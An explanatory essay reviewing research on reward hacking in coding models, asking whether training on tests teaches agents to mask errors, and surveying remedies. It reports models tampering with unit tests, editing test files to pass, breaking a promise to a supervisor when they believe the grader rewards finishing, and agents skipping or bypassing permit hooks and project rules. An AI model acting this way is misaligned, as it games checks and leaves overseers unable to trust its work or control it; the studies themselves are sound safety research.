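Outside researchers can seldom compare successive checkpoints of a commercial model, because companies rarely release them. The safety lab Apollo Research did so in a joint study with OpenAI. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested four checkpoints of o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The study measured how much each checkpoint's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader rewarded. One of the behaviours was the choice between catching errors and failing fast.

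### Opposite beliefs about the grader

A model that writes what users want and a model that writes what its grader rewards produce the same code unless the two goals conflict, so the experiment had to create a conflict. Stating the conflict in the prompt gave unstable results, because a capable model may treat the prompt as a test. GPT-5.5 favoured the grader over users by 40 percentage points when the user's message described the conflict, but favoured users by 5 points when an extra line named the task "subtle_bug".

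So the researchers changed the models' beliefs by training them further on fictional memos, news articles and meeting transcripts written by a language model. These were set in a world where, for example, OpenAI's graders reward code that catches errors. About 4,600 documents conveyed each preference. They described what the grader rewarded but avoided showing AI models acting on that preference, so that a checkpoint could not simply copy the behaviour.

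Each measurement needed two copies of the same checkpoint. One copy learned that the grader prefers catching errors and that users prefer failing fast, and the other learned the reverse. In early trials, the documents had described only one party's preference, and models assumed that the other parties shared it. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned of a fictional European law on coding style and reasoned that the leadership must want everyone to obey it.

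The study used three style choices:

- building a list with a compact expression (a comprehension) or with a loop
- putting text in single or double quotes
- catching specific exceptions and returning a fallback, or stopping with an assertion or another exception

The four parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional law. They form six pairs, so each checkpoint needed 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 fine-tuned models, for a total of 144. Each model wrote code in 14 evaluations. Some were plain programming tasks, while others placed the code inside a dilemma, such as whether to falsify an airline's safety report. For this part of the study, the researchers scored only the style of the code.

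### How the measure works

Suppose each of the two copies writes 300 programs. The copy that learned that the grader prefers catching errors does so in 240 of them, or 80%. The copy that learned the reverse does so in 150, or 50%. The odds are the number of programs that catch errors divided by the number that don't, so they are 240/60 = 4 for the first copy and 150/150 = 1 for the second. The log-odds gap is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two:

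ln 4 − ln 1 ≈ 1.39

A positive gap means that the code follows the grader's supposed preference, and a negative one means that it follows the other party's.

A difference in percentage points would understate changes near 0% and 100%. A model that catches errors in 95% of its programs can improve by at most 5 points. Going from 95% to 98.7% quadruples the odds, so that change also counts as 1.39. To avoid infinite odds, the researchers add one imaginary program of each kind to every count, which lowers the gap in the example to 1.37.

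The gap measures how much a model's beliefs about the grader's preferences change the code it writes. A model that catches errors in 97% of its programs regardless of what it believes about the grader has a gap of zero, as does one that catches them in 3%. Even a large gap cannot show that ordinary training made masking more common.

### Later checkpoints follow the grader more

The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over the three style choices and all 14 evaluations, grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party the grader was set against. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap grew for each of the four main evaluations and for the average.

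| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Task with a promise to a supervisor | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Ethical dilemmas | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Practice exercises done as an agent | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The average gap changed much less for pairs that did not include the grader, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to what anyone wanted. In a hand-picked example from Højmark and colleagues, a late checkpoint answers 4 when a user asks for a random odd number and a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even numbers.

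The evidence is weakest in the practice exercises, which most resemble a coding agent's everyday work. The researchers don't know why. The models may seek reward less in that setting or recall the documents less often.

Recall could also explain part of the overall trend, because the documents' claims appear more often in later checkpoints' reasoning. When Højmark and colleagues counted only the answers whose reasoning correctly recalled a preference, the average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997. But on the ten added dilemma tasks, this filter kept no more than 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers, so the check uses little data. The trend could also arise because a better programmer associates coding style more closely with graders than with users or executives. The researchers suggest testing this by pitting the grader against Python's official style guide, but they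 have not yet done so. They also studied only one training run of one model.

A second experiment, with more at stake, used new documents describing tasks that an agent could finish only by secretly breaking a rule. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted an honest admission of failure. In the other, the grader rewarded the admission and the leadership wanted the task finished. The researchers then gave the models a programming task that required a certain editing tool, but made them promise a supervisor never to use it. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

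An agent that returns 0 for a missing total also finishes the job instead of reporting that it can't. The comparison is imperfect because the promise forces the model to notice the conflict, whereas an agent may write `return 0` out of habit. But the experiment makes it plausible that a model late in training would hide a failure if it expected the grader to reward a finished task.

### Error handling on its own

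For o3, Højmark and colleagues report the gap only as an average across the three style choices, so the growth could in principle have come from quotation marks and lists, with error handling unchanged.

They do give separate results for two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version of each with reinforcement learning on unit tests, and both had learned to earn reward by tampering with the tests. On the short Python tasks, beliefs about the grader affected error handling much more in the altered gpt-oss-120b than in the original, and the altered Kimi K2.5 also showed a larger gap than its original. The other two style choices followed the same pattern. For comprehensions, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Across models, the three gaps tended to rise and fall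 together, although each correlation rests on only three pairs of parties. o3's error handling therefore probably also became more sensitive to the grader, but this is not established.

Kimi K2.5 is also an exception to the complaint about agents. In the task with the promise, both versions almost never wrote a `try` block, regardless of what the documents had taught them, and they mentioned those beliefs in only about 1% of their reasoning. Training therefore doesn't make a model handle errors the same way in every setting.

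In the study, before the o3 checkpoints had read any documents, the share of programs on the short Python tasks that caught errors instead of using assertions was "similarly close to the edge" at all four checkpoints, meaning that each had a strong preference of about the same strength. This gives no sign that the training between the earliest and latest checkpoints made catching errors more common. However, the earliest checkpoint had already been through some reinforcement learning, and a rate that starts near its maximum has little room to rise. The tasks were also small, such as picking out the names that begin with A, and seldom require a decision about malformed state.

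Catching an error isn't always masking it, either. One of the fictional documents, a company style guide, recommends a function that checks whether a score lies between 0 and 1, raises a `ValueError` if it doesn't, and immediately catches that error itself. Applied to the shop, the pattern looks like this:

```python
def order_total(order):
    try:
        if order["total"] != sum(order["lines"]):
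            raise ValueError("total does not match lines")
        return order["total"]
    except ValueError:
        return 0
```

This code detects the broken invariant and then hides it. The style guide's version is milder because it logs a warning and returns "unknown", which is clearly not a score. Another rule in the guide is to raise exceptions with informative messages. A model that adopted this "defensive" style might mask more errors, detect more of them, or both.

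### When a grader accepts the wrong answer

Other experiments have tested more directly whether rewarding a passed check teaches models to pass it without doing the task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) used logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle presents several trains, some going east and some west, and the model has to state a rule such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A lenient checker tests only whether the answer sorts those trains correctly, so a bare list of the eastbound trains passes. A strict checker renames the trains first, so the list fails but a real rule still passes.

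Two identical models went through the same training, except that one had a lenient checker and the other a strict one. Partway through training, the model with the lenient checker began giving more and more answers that the strict checker would have rejected, while the other model hardly ever did. Because only the checker differed, the leniency must have caused these shortcuts, at least in these puzzles.

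The shop's test that checks customers' names but not their orders' totals is lenient in the same way.

Helff and colleagues also compared finished models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 took no shortcuts, while the GPT-5 family did. GPT-5-mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. These model families differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning, so the comparison is weaker evidence of its effect than the training experiment.

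*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) examined where such behaviour starts. Models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and could edit both the puzzle file and the test file. Training rewarded them for passing the test and formatting the answer correctly, while a separate score, hidden from the models, recorded whether they had solved the original puzzle. With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to pass the test without solving the puzzle, and the other six got better at solving it.

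The researchers then repeated the training with an extra first stage, in which models imitated about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these solutions cheated, but the researchers hadn't filtered them out because they kept every solution that passed the test. After the imitation stage, the models still hardly ever cheated. Reinforcement learning then raised the cheating rate above 96% in two of them but left it near zero in another, Llama 3.1 8B.

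The result fits the idea that models learn to mask errors from human code, which has plenty of examples, and that rewards for passed tests strengthen the habit. But masking should spread more slowly than cheating did here, because rewriting a test guarantees a pass, while masking an error works only when the test doesn't depend on the missing value.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) supports a similar distinction between what the base model contributes and what training contributes. It contrasts the view that models inherit their gaming from the base model with the view that reinforcement learning amplifies it. Using frozen base models as controls, it finds that training changes how often a model gives answers that the checker accepts, but not the mix of those answers. If masking works the same way, a base model would already mask errors in the ways that programmers complain about, only less often.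 Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in the older models, but that doesn't rule this out, since a rare behaviour is easy to miss in a limited number of attempts.

Developers may not notice the change as it happens. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses mathematically how average reward can rise while correctness falls. Suppose that early in training 60% of a model's programs are correct and another 5% are wrong but pass the tests. Later, 50% are correct and 25% are wrong but pass. The average reward has risen from 65% to 75% even though fewer programs are correct. The paper also proves that even the complete record of training gives no advantage in detecting the wrong answers that pass. Finding them requires an outside check, such as adding up the shop's orders by hand.

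Thorough tests leave much less to exploit. *X-Coder* (2026) examined 700 attempts at competition problems by a model trained with reinforcement learning. Sixty attempts (8.6%) contained memorized sample answers or a constant guess, and 59 of those failed every hidden test. The other one passed because it also contained a correct general solution. If masked errors failed as often, the probability q that a masked result passes would be close to zero, and masking would earn almost no reward. Competition problems are unusual, though, because their tests check the whole output, while a project's tests may check only a small part of it.

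Companies that train coding agents mostly report a shortcut other than masking. *Maco-RL* (2026) and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) report that agents earned rewards by finding an existing fix, for example in the project's history, instead of working one out. A copied fix may be good code that hides nothing. These reports are evidence that agents take easier routes to a reward when they find them, but they are not direct evidence of masking.

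### An experiment that would isolate masking

None of these studies counts how often a model's code masks errors before and after training on tests. The comparison Parris proposes would not supply these counts, because it concerns training on human feedback.

Open models make a first experiment fairly easy. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) compares checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model family, from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The earlier checkpoints had already been trained on people's or models' preferences between pairs of answers, so preference training alone could not explain a difference between the two. The study concerns instruction following, but researchers could test the same checkpoints on the shop's damaged orders. If the reinforcement learning stage mixed programming with other tasks, the comparison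 would not show which tasks caused the difference.

A stronger design would borrow Helff and colleagues' method and train three copies of one checkpoint on the same programming tasks:

1. The first copy earns its reward by passing ordinary tests.
2. The second has to pass the same tests plus others that require an exception when data breaks an invariant.
3. The third imitates correct solutions for the same amount of computing time, with no reward for passing tests.

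If masking rose only in the first copy, the ordinary tests would be the likely cause. If it rose in all three, that would suggest a cause the copies share, such as the tasks. If masking stayed level in the first copy, the habit probably came from an earlier stage or from training this experiment left out.

Scoring should depend on what the programs do, because counting `try` blocks would repeat the ambiguity in the o3 study. Researchers would run each program on sound and damaged data and record whether it rejected, repaired, masked or ignored the damage. The task would have to state who is responsible for checking the data, which ContractEval's prompts often left open. Some tasks should also include failures that a program should tolerate, such as a network timeout, so that a model couldn't score well by raising an exception at every opportunity.

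The number of tasks matters too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the masking rate from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each copy needs roughly this many different tasks:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take about 290 tasks, and detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,090. The researchers would also need to repeat the training, since two runs with identical settings can differ by chance.

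If masking did rise in the first copy, Højmark and colleagues' method could help explain what the model had learned. The researchers would fine-tune that copy on documents saying that graders reward exceptions and users prefer fallbacks, and fine-tune a duplicate on documents saying the reverse. If the model told that graders reward exceptions masked far fewer errors than the other, it would be adjusting its code to suit the grader. If both masked errors equally often, despite recalling the documents correctly, masking would look more like a habit that no longer depends on what the model expects a grader to reward.

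## What changes the behaviour

Researchers have not yet isolated why agents mask errors, but developers already try to reduce it by writing rules for their agents, asking for a contract before any code, or setting up checks that reject bad work. Some researchers have also changed what training rewards. How well these remedies work is a clue to the cause. If agents mask errors only because they don't know an invariant, such as that every order has a total, telling them should be enough. A habit from training might persist even when the agent knows the rule.

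### Rules in project files

Many software projects keep a file named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which coding agents load at the start of a session. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of these files, found at least one rule in 98.2% of the projects' instructions. The most common specific subjects were checking work before declaring it done (49.7%) and writing tests (48.2%). The shop could add two rules of its own:

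```text
An order's total always equals the sum of its lines.
Never return a default value for a missing total. Raise an error.
```

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents obey such files. The researchers collected 621 versions of the files from 268 repositories, along with 6,541 commits that agents made while those versions were in force. A language model picked out the instructions that could be checked from the changed files, which excluded ones like "Run the linter" that leave no trace there. A model then wrote several scripts to check each instruction, and the researchers kept a script only if it passed enough trial cases and at least one other script agreed with it. The remaining scripts gave a verdict on 2,053 instructions.

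Agents followed 54.4% of these instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. This split is partly because about a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit and could score only 0% or 100%. But even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% scored 0% or 100%. Agents followed instructions about how to write code more often than instructions about testing. This is mildly encouraging for a rule against default values, but the study's categories are too broad to isolate rules about error handling.

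These figures are rough. When the researchers inspected 94 of the scripts, 71.3% correctly implemented their instruction. Some of the others were too strict because they treated an example in the file as a requirement. Many scripts passed a commit by default when they found nothing to check. The study had no comparison group without instructions, so agents may have followed some rules only because they would have written the same code anyway. Voria and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents used tools named in a context file far more often than tools it didn't name, which is better evidence that the files have an effect. The files also raised costs by about 20%.

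The 37.3% figure is evidence against the idea that agents mask errors only because they can't see the whole program. Agents broke many rules that their tools had presumably loaded for them.

Agents seldom look for rules that their tools do not load. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) studied open-source projects' policies on AI-written contributions and found that agents opened the policy file in 3.5% of 347 runs. Once reminded, agents followed rules that added a step to finished work, such as disclosing that an AI wrote it. No agent reliably obeyed an instruction to withdraw a contribution, and a stronger model did no better. A ban on fallbacks may be hard to follow for a similar reason, because an agent whose report already runs and prints 350 would have to replace an apparent success with an error. The comparison is loose, since changing `return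 0` to `raise` gives up much less than withdrawing a whole contribution.

Individual programmers report that coding agents can fail to read written rules, or read them and still break them. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* (2026) reports that Claude Code often didn't read `CLAUDE.md` and looked for the smallest patch that passed the current tests. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, describes an agent that read and acknowledged a rule requiring a permit file with every pull request, then submitted one without the file.

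In a later post, DAPLab complains that rules files are only text, which an agent can disregard. One example is an agent that wraps everything in exception handlers instead of fixing the fault. The post calls for enforcement, but much of what it recommends also relies on text, such as placing the relevant rules at the top of the prompt and having the agent tick off the steps of a written plan. These measures may help, but an agent can tick off a step it has not done.

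### One sentence about preserving code

A controlled experiment shows more clearly what an instruction can do. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small faults into each of 400 short Python functions, for example by reversing a comparison. Because they had introduced the faults themselves, they knew the smallest repair for each function, which never changed more than two lines. They asked models to fix each function, and in a second condition they also asked them to keep as much of the original code as possible.

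The paper measured how far each repair went beyond the known one. If a function has 100 tokens and the known repair changes one, that repair's edit distance is 0.01. A model that changes 20 tokens scores 0.20, an excess of 0.19. For repairs that passed the tests, the excess averaged 0.195 over 50 combinations of model and settings. The extra sentence lowered it to 0.131, and the share of functions repaired correctly rose by 2.3 percentage points.

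The experiment is relevant to masking because 64.2% of the 530 largest unnecessary rewrites by five leading models added broad validation, extra checks or fallbacks. In one case, changing a single line would have been enough to pass all five tests, but GPT-5.4 inserted 60 lines, including input validation and "NaN masking", which probably means leaving missing values out of the calculation. Bugs in list positions and conditions led to the largest rewrites. The researchers think a model can take a one-token bug there as a sign of missing preconditions and then treat the rest of the function as unreliable.

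The 64.2% figure includes both checks that raise an exception and fallbacks that hide one, so it is not a rate of masking. Zhu and colleagues do not report how much the sentence reduced this kind of addition.

One sentence removed about a third of the excess, so the models can evidently make smaller repairs but don't by default. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models behave as if someone had asked for robust code. But the original request was only "Fix and complete my function". The word "complete" may have prompted some additions, but there was no mention of robustness, so the models probably learned to assume it in training. They could have learned it from human code, people's ratings and test rewards.

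### Writing the contract first

Another remedy is to have a model write a contract, a statement of what the program must do, before it writes the code. *Better Specifications, Better Code* tested three versions of this on 1,007 competition problems. In the simplest, a model wrote a contract and then wrote code with the contract in its prompt. In the second, a copy of the model fine-tuned on 2,056 problem–contract pairs wrote the contract, and the original model wrote the code. In the third, the fine-tuned copy also checked its contract against the problem and tried to repair any defects. The table gives the percentage of problems solved and, in the last column, the share of final contracts that human reviewers judged correct.

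| Model | No contract | Contract first | Fine-tuned contract | Checked and repaired | Correct contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 14.6 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 17.9 | 17 |
| Ministral-3 (14B) | 18.0 | 18.7 | 20.5 | 21.1 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (14B) | 15.6 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 17.7 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (32B) | 15.8 | 16.2 | 17.0 | 17.4 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 19.7 | 19.8 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 42 |

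The gains are consistent but small. For Qwen3.5, the whole procedure solved 15 more problems out of 1,007. Most of the contracts were wrong, vague or incomplete even after repair. Qwen3.5's checking step missed 185 of 481 defective contracts and wrongly flagged 211 of 526 sound ones. For DeepSeek-Coder, repairs turned 32 failures into successes but also turned 20 successes into failures.

Programs written from correct contracts passed much more often, 25 to 36% of the time depending on the model. An easy problem makes both a correct contract and a correct program more likely, so this doesn't show that the correct contract causes the correct program.

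The study scored programs only on whether they passed the tests, so a program lost no points for stating a precondition and never checking it. In ContractEval, models given a written contract still accepted most bad inputs. Contracts seem to help a model work out what to calculate, which supports the view that some faults come from misunderstanding the task. These results don't yet offer much evidence about masking.

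### A loop that returns the error

A type checker or a test can refuse code and tell the agent why, and the agent can try again. Suppose the shop builds every `Order` with `parse_order`, which rejects a wrong total, and its `revenue` function accepts only a list of orders. Someone asks an agent for a report that starts from raw records, and the agent writes:

```python
def report(records: list[dict]) -> int:
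    return revenue(records)
```

The type checker refuses this because `records` contains raw dictionaries. The agent receives the line number and the type that `revenue` expects, and tries again:

```python
def report(records: list[dict]) -> int:
    orders = []
    for record in records:
        try:
            orders.append(parse_order(record))
        except ValueError:
            continue
    return revenue(orders)
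```

The code now passes type checking, since everything in `orders` is an `Order`. But the handler silently dropped order 3, and the report shows 350. The types kept a malformed order out of the sum but didn't ensure that anyone would find out about it.

The shop therefore also needs a test that gives `report` the damaged order and requires a `ValueError`. A hook, a script that runs automatically before the agent can submit its work, runs the test. It fails because no exception occurred, the hook blocks the submission, and the agent sees the message. Its third version has no handler:

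```python
def report(records: list[dict]) -> int:
    return revenue([parse_order(record) for record in records])
```

Both checks pass. On the real data, the program stops with "order 3: total does not match lines". The loop works only if the agent can't edit the test or switch off the hook, because either would be an easier way to finish.

Some evidence suggests that feedback loops work where a rules file fails. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* found that a feedback loop was enough to get agents to disclose AI use and verify their work. The paper suggests that a bot could achieve most of this by reading the proposed changes and replying once. The loop did not fix agents' failure to withdraw their work when they should have.

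Meiklejohn's experience shows that where a check runs matters a great deal. He was building an app for music fans with Claude, and first required permits through a rule in `AGENTS.md` and a check on the project's server. After agents submitted work without permits, he added a hook to stop them earlier, but someone had to install it in each copy of the project, and agents had no reason to because it wasn't part of their task. Over about three weeks they skipped, broke or bypassed the permit nine times. Meiklejohn recommends replacing rules that agents can ignore with barriers that block them. His account covers one project, and Claude wrote most of the faulty hooks as well as the code they were meant to control.

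### Proofs for 123 libraries

A proof checker is stricter than a test because it accepts only an argument that covers every permitted input. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that specializes in such proofs. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude then proved that, within stated limits, the programs would never crash.

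According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply only to 239 test programs for 123 open-source libraries, with inputs under 64 MB and a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. Each proof shows that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The Russian software site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One of them, in the widely used library libexpat, let a program write past the end of a block of memory.

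This is strong evidence that a model can establish demanding properties when a checker requires them, which makes it hard to argue that agents mask errors because they can't do anything more rigorous. Another Anthropic project suggests that models can also work out which properties should hold. An agent inferred general properties of popular Python packages, tested them on many generated inputs, and found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and pandas. People had to check the agent's findings before reporting them, since a property that looks right may not be one the developers intended.

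However, most of what the 123-library project proved would still hold for code that masks malformed state. A library that replaced every malformed value with 0 would never crash on one. The ban on failed assertions rules out more, because the proof then covers any condition a test asserts about the library's output. But a program with no assertions can return any wrong value and still exit normally.

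For the shop's report, a specification that rules out masking needs two parts:

- If every order's total equals the sum of its lines, `report` returns the sum of the totals.
- Otherwise, `report` raises a `ValueError`.

The version that prints 350 violates the second part of the specification, so it could not have a valid proof. The first part is also necessary, because without it a program that always raised an error would satisfy the specification.

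Few agents today work under a proof checker. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests*, a position paper, argues that benchmarks should require proofs, and reports that models released up to April 2026 passed tests far more often than they could prove their code correct. If training also required proofs, code that hid malformed data but happened to pass the tests would no longer earn a reward, provided the specification said how to handle such data.

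### Rewards for smaller repairs

Zhu and colleagues also tried to train the tendency to over-edit out of a small model, Qwen3-4B. The training data consisted of programs with between one and ten inserted faults. In the reinforcement learning version, a repair that failed the tests earned −0.2, and one that passed earned

0.1 − excess edit distance

A repair with an excess of 0.05 therefore received a reward of 0.05, and one with an excess of 0.35 received −0.25, which is lower than the reward for failing. The researchers compared this reward with three others on kinds of fault that had not appeared in training.

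| What the reward measured | Repaired correctly | Excess edit distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Small edits | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Small edits and simple code | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.769 |
| Passing the tests and small edits | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

"Complexity" here mainly reflects branches and nesting, which needless checks increase. The training in the first row is the closest to ordinary training on tests, and the model made bulky repairs after it. This is consistent with test rewards doing nothing to discourage unnecessary handlers. It doesn't show that the rewards cause them, since the model may have made equally bulky repairs before this training.

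Rewarding code quality directly can backfire. In the third row, adding a measure of simplicity to the reward produced more complex code than rewarding passing tests alone. Zhu and colleagues think the measure was too coarse for such small repairs.

The copy of the model trained to imitate perfect minimal repairs fixed 93.2% of functions with familiar kinds of fault but only 45.8% with new ones, and its score on a separate programming benchmark fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. The copy trained by reinforcement learning kept its general ability. It also made smaller edits when fixing real bugs in Java, a language the training didn't cover, and the number it fixed barely changed. The researchers conclude that making small edits is largely a preference a model can learn, rather than a new skill.

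Rewarding small edits would be a poor way to reduce masking, though. Such a reward penalizes `raise ValueError` as much as `return 0` if both add a line, so adding a check that the shop's code needs would lower the reward. A model trained this way might write fewer handlers that hide malformed state but leave more of it unchecked. Tests that supply damaged orders and require an error would target the problem directly, but none of the rewards that Zhu and colleagues compared included such tests.

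### What enforcement costs

A strict program rejects valid data when its invariants are wrong. Suppose the shop starts offering discounts, so that an order with lines of 60 and 40 has a total of 90. The constructor still requires the total to equal the sum of the lines, so it rejects every discounted order and the shop loses sales. Wrong invariants are more likely when agents write their own contracts. *Better Specifications, Better Code* found that a wrong clause was the main defect in 6% to 40% of the final contracts, depending on the model.

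Proofs do not remove this risk. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a developer at Anthropic who had Claude translate some of the company's code into a formal language and got 16 sets of bug fixes as a result. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that a proof verifies only the model and specification someone wrote. As proofs get easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the hard part. Keles is optimistic about formal verification, but his *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

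Enforcement can also block legitimate work. One of Meiklejohn's hooks created a new evidence file before every submission and then blocked the submission because a file had changed, so nobody could submit anything.

His gate then failed during a live concert, when his users most wanted the app. An agent had added a heart animation to the chat. React, the library that draws the app's pages, requires each component to call certain functions the same number of times whenever it draws, and the new code broke that rule in a component that wraps nearly every page. React raised an error, as it should when a program breaks one of its invariants, and every page went blank. The people at the concert would have been much better off with a missing heart animation than with a blank screen.

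The pull request had a permit, an evidence file and passing tests, but the tests checked the page only while it was loading, before the fault appeared. Meiklejohn could not wait the ten minutes or so that the permit gate and the tests would have taken to undo the change, so he bypassed them and restored an earlier version by hand. He later changed the tests so that any uncaught error on a page blocks a release.
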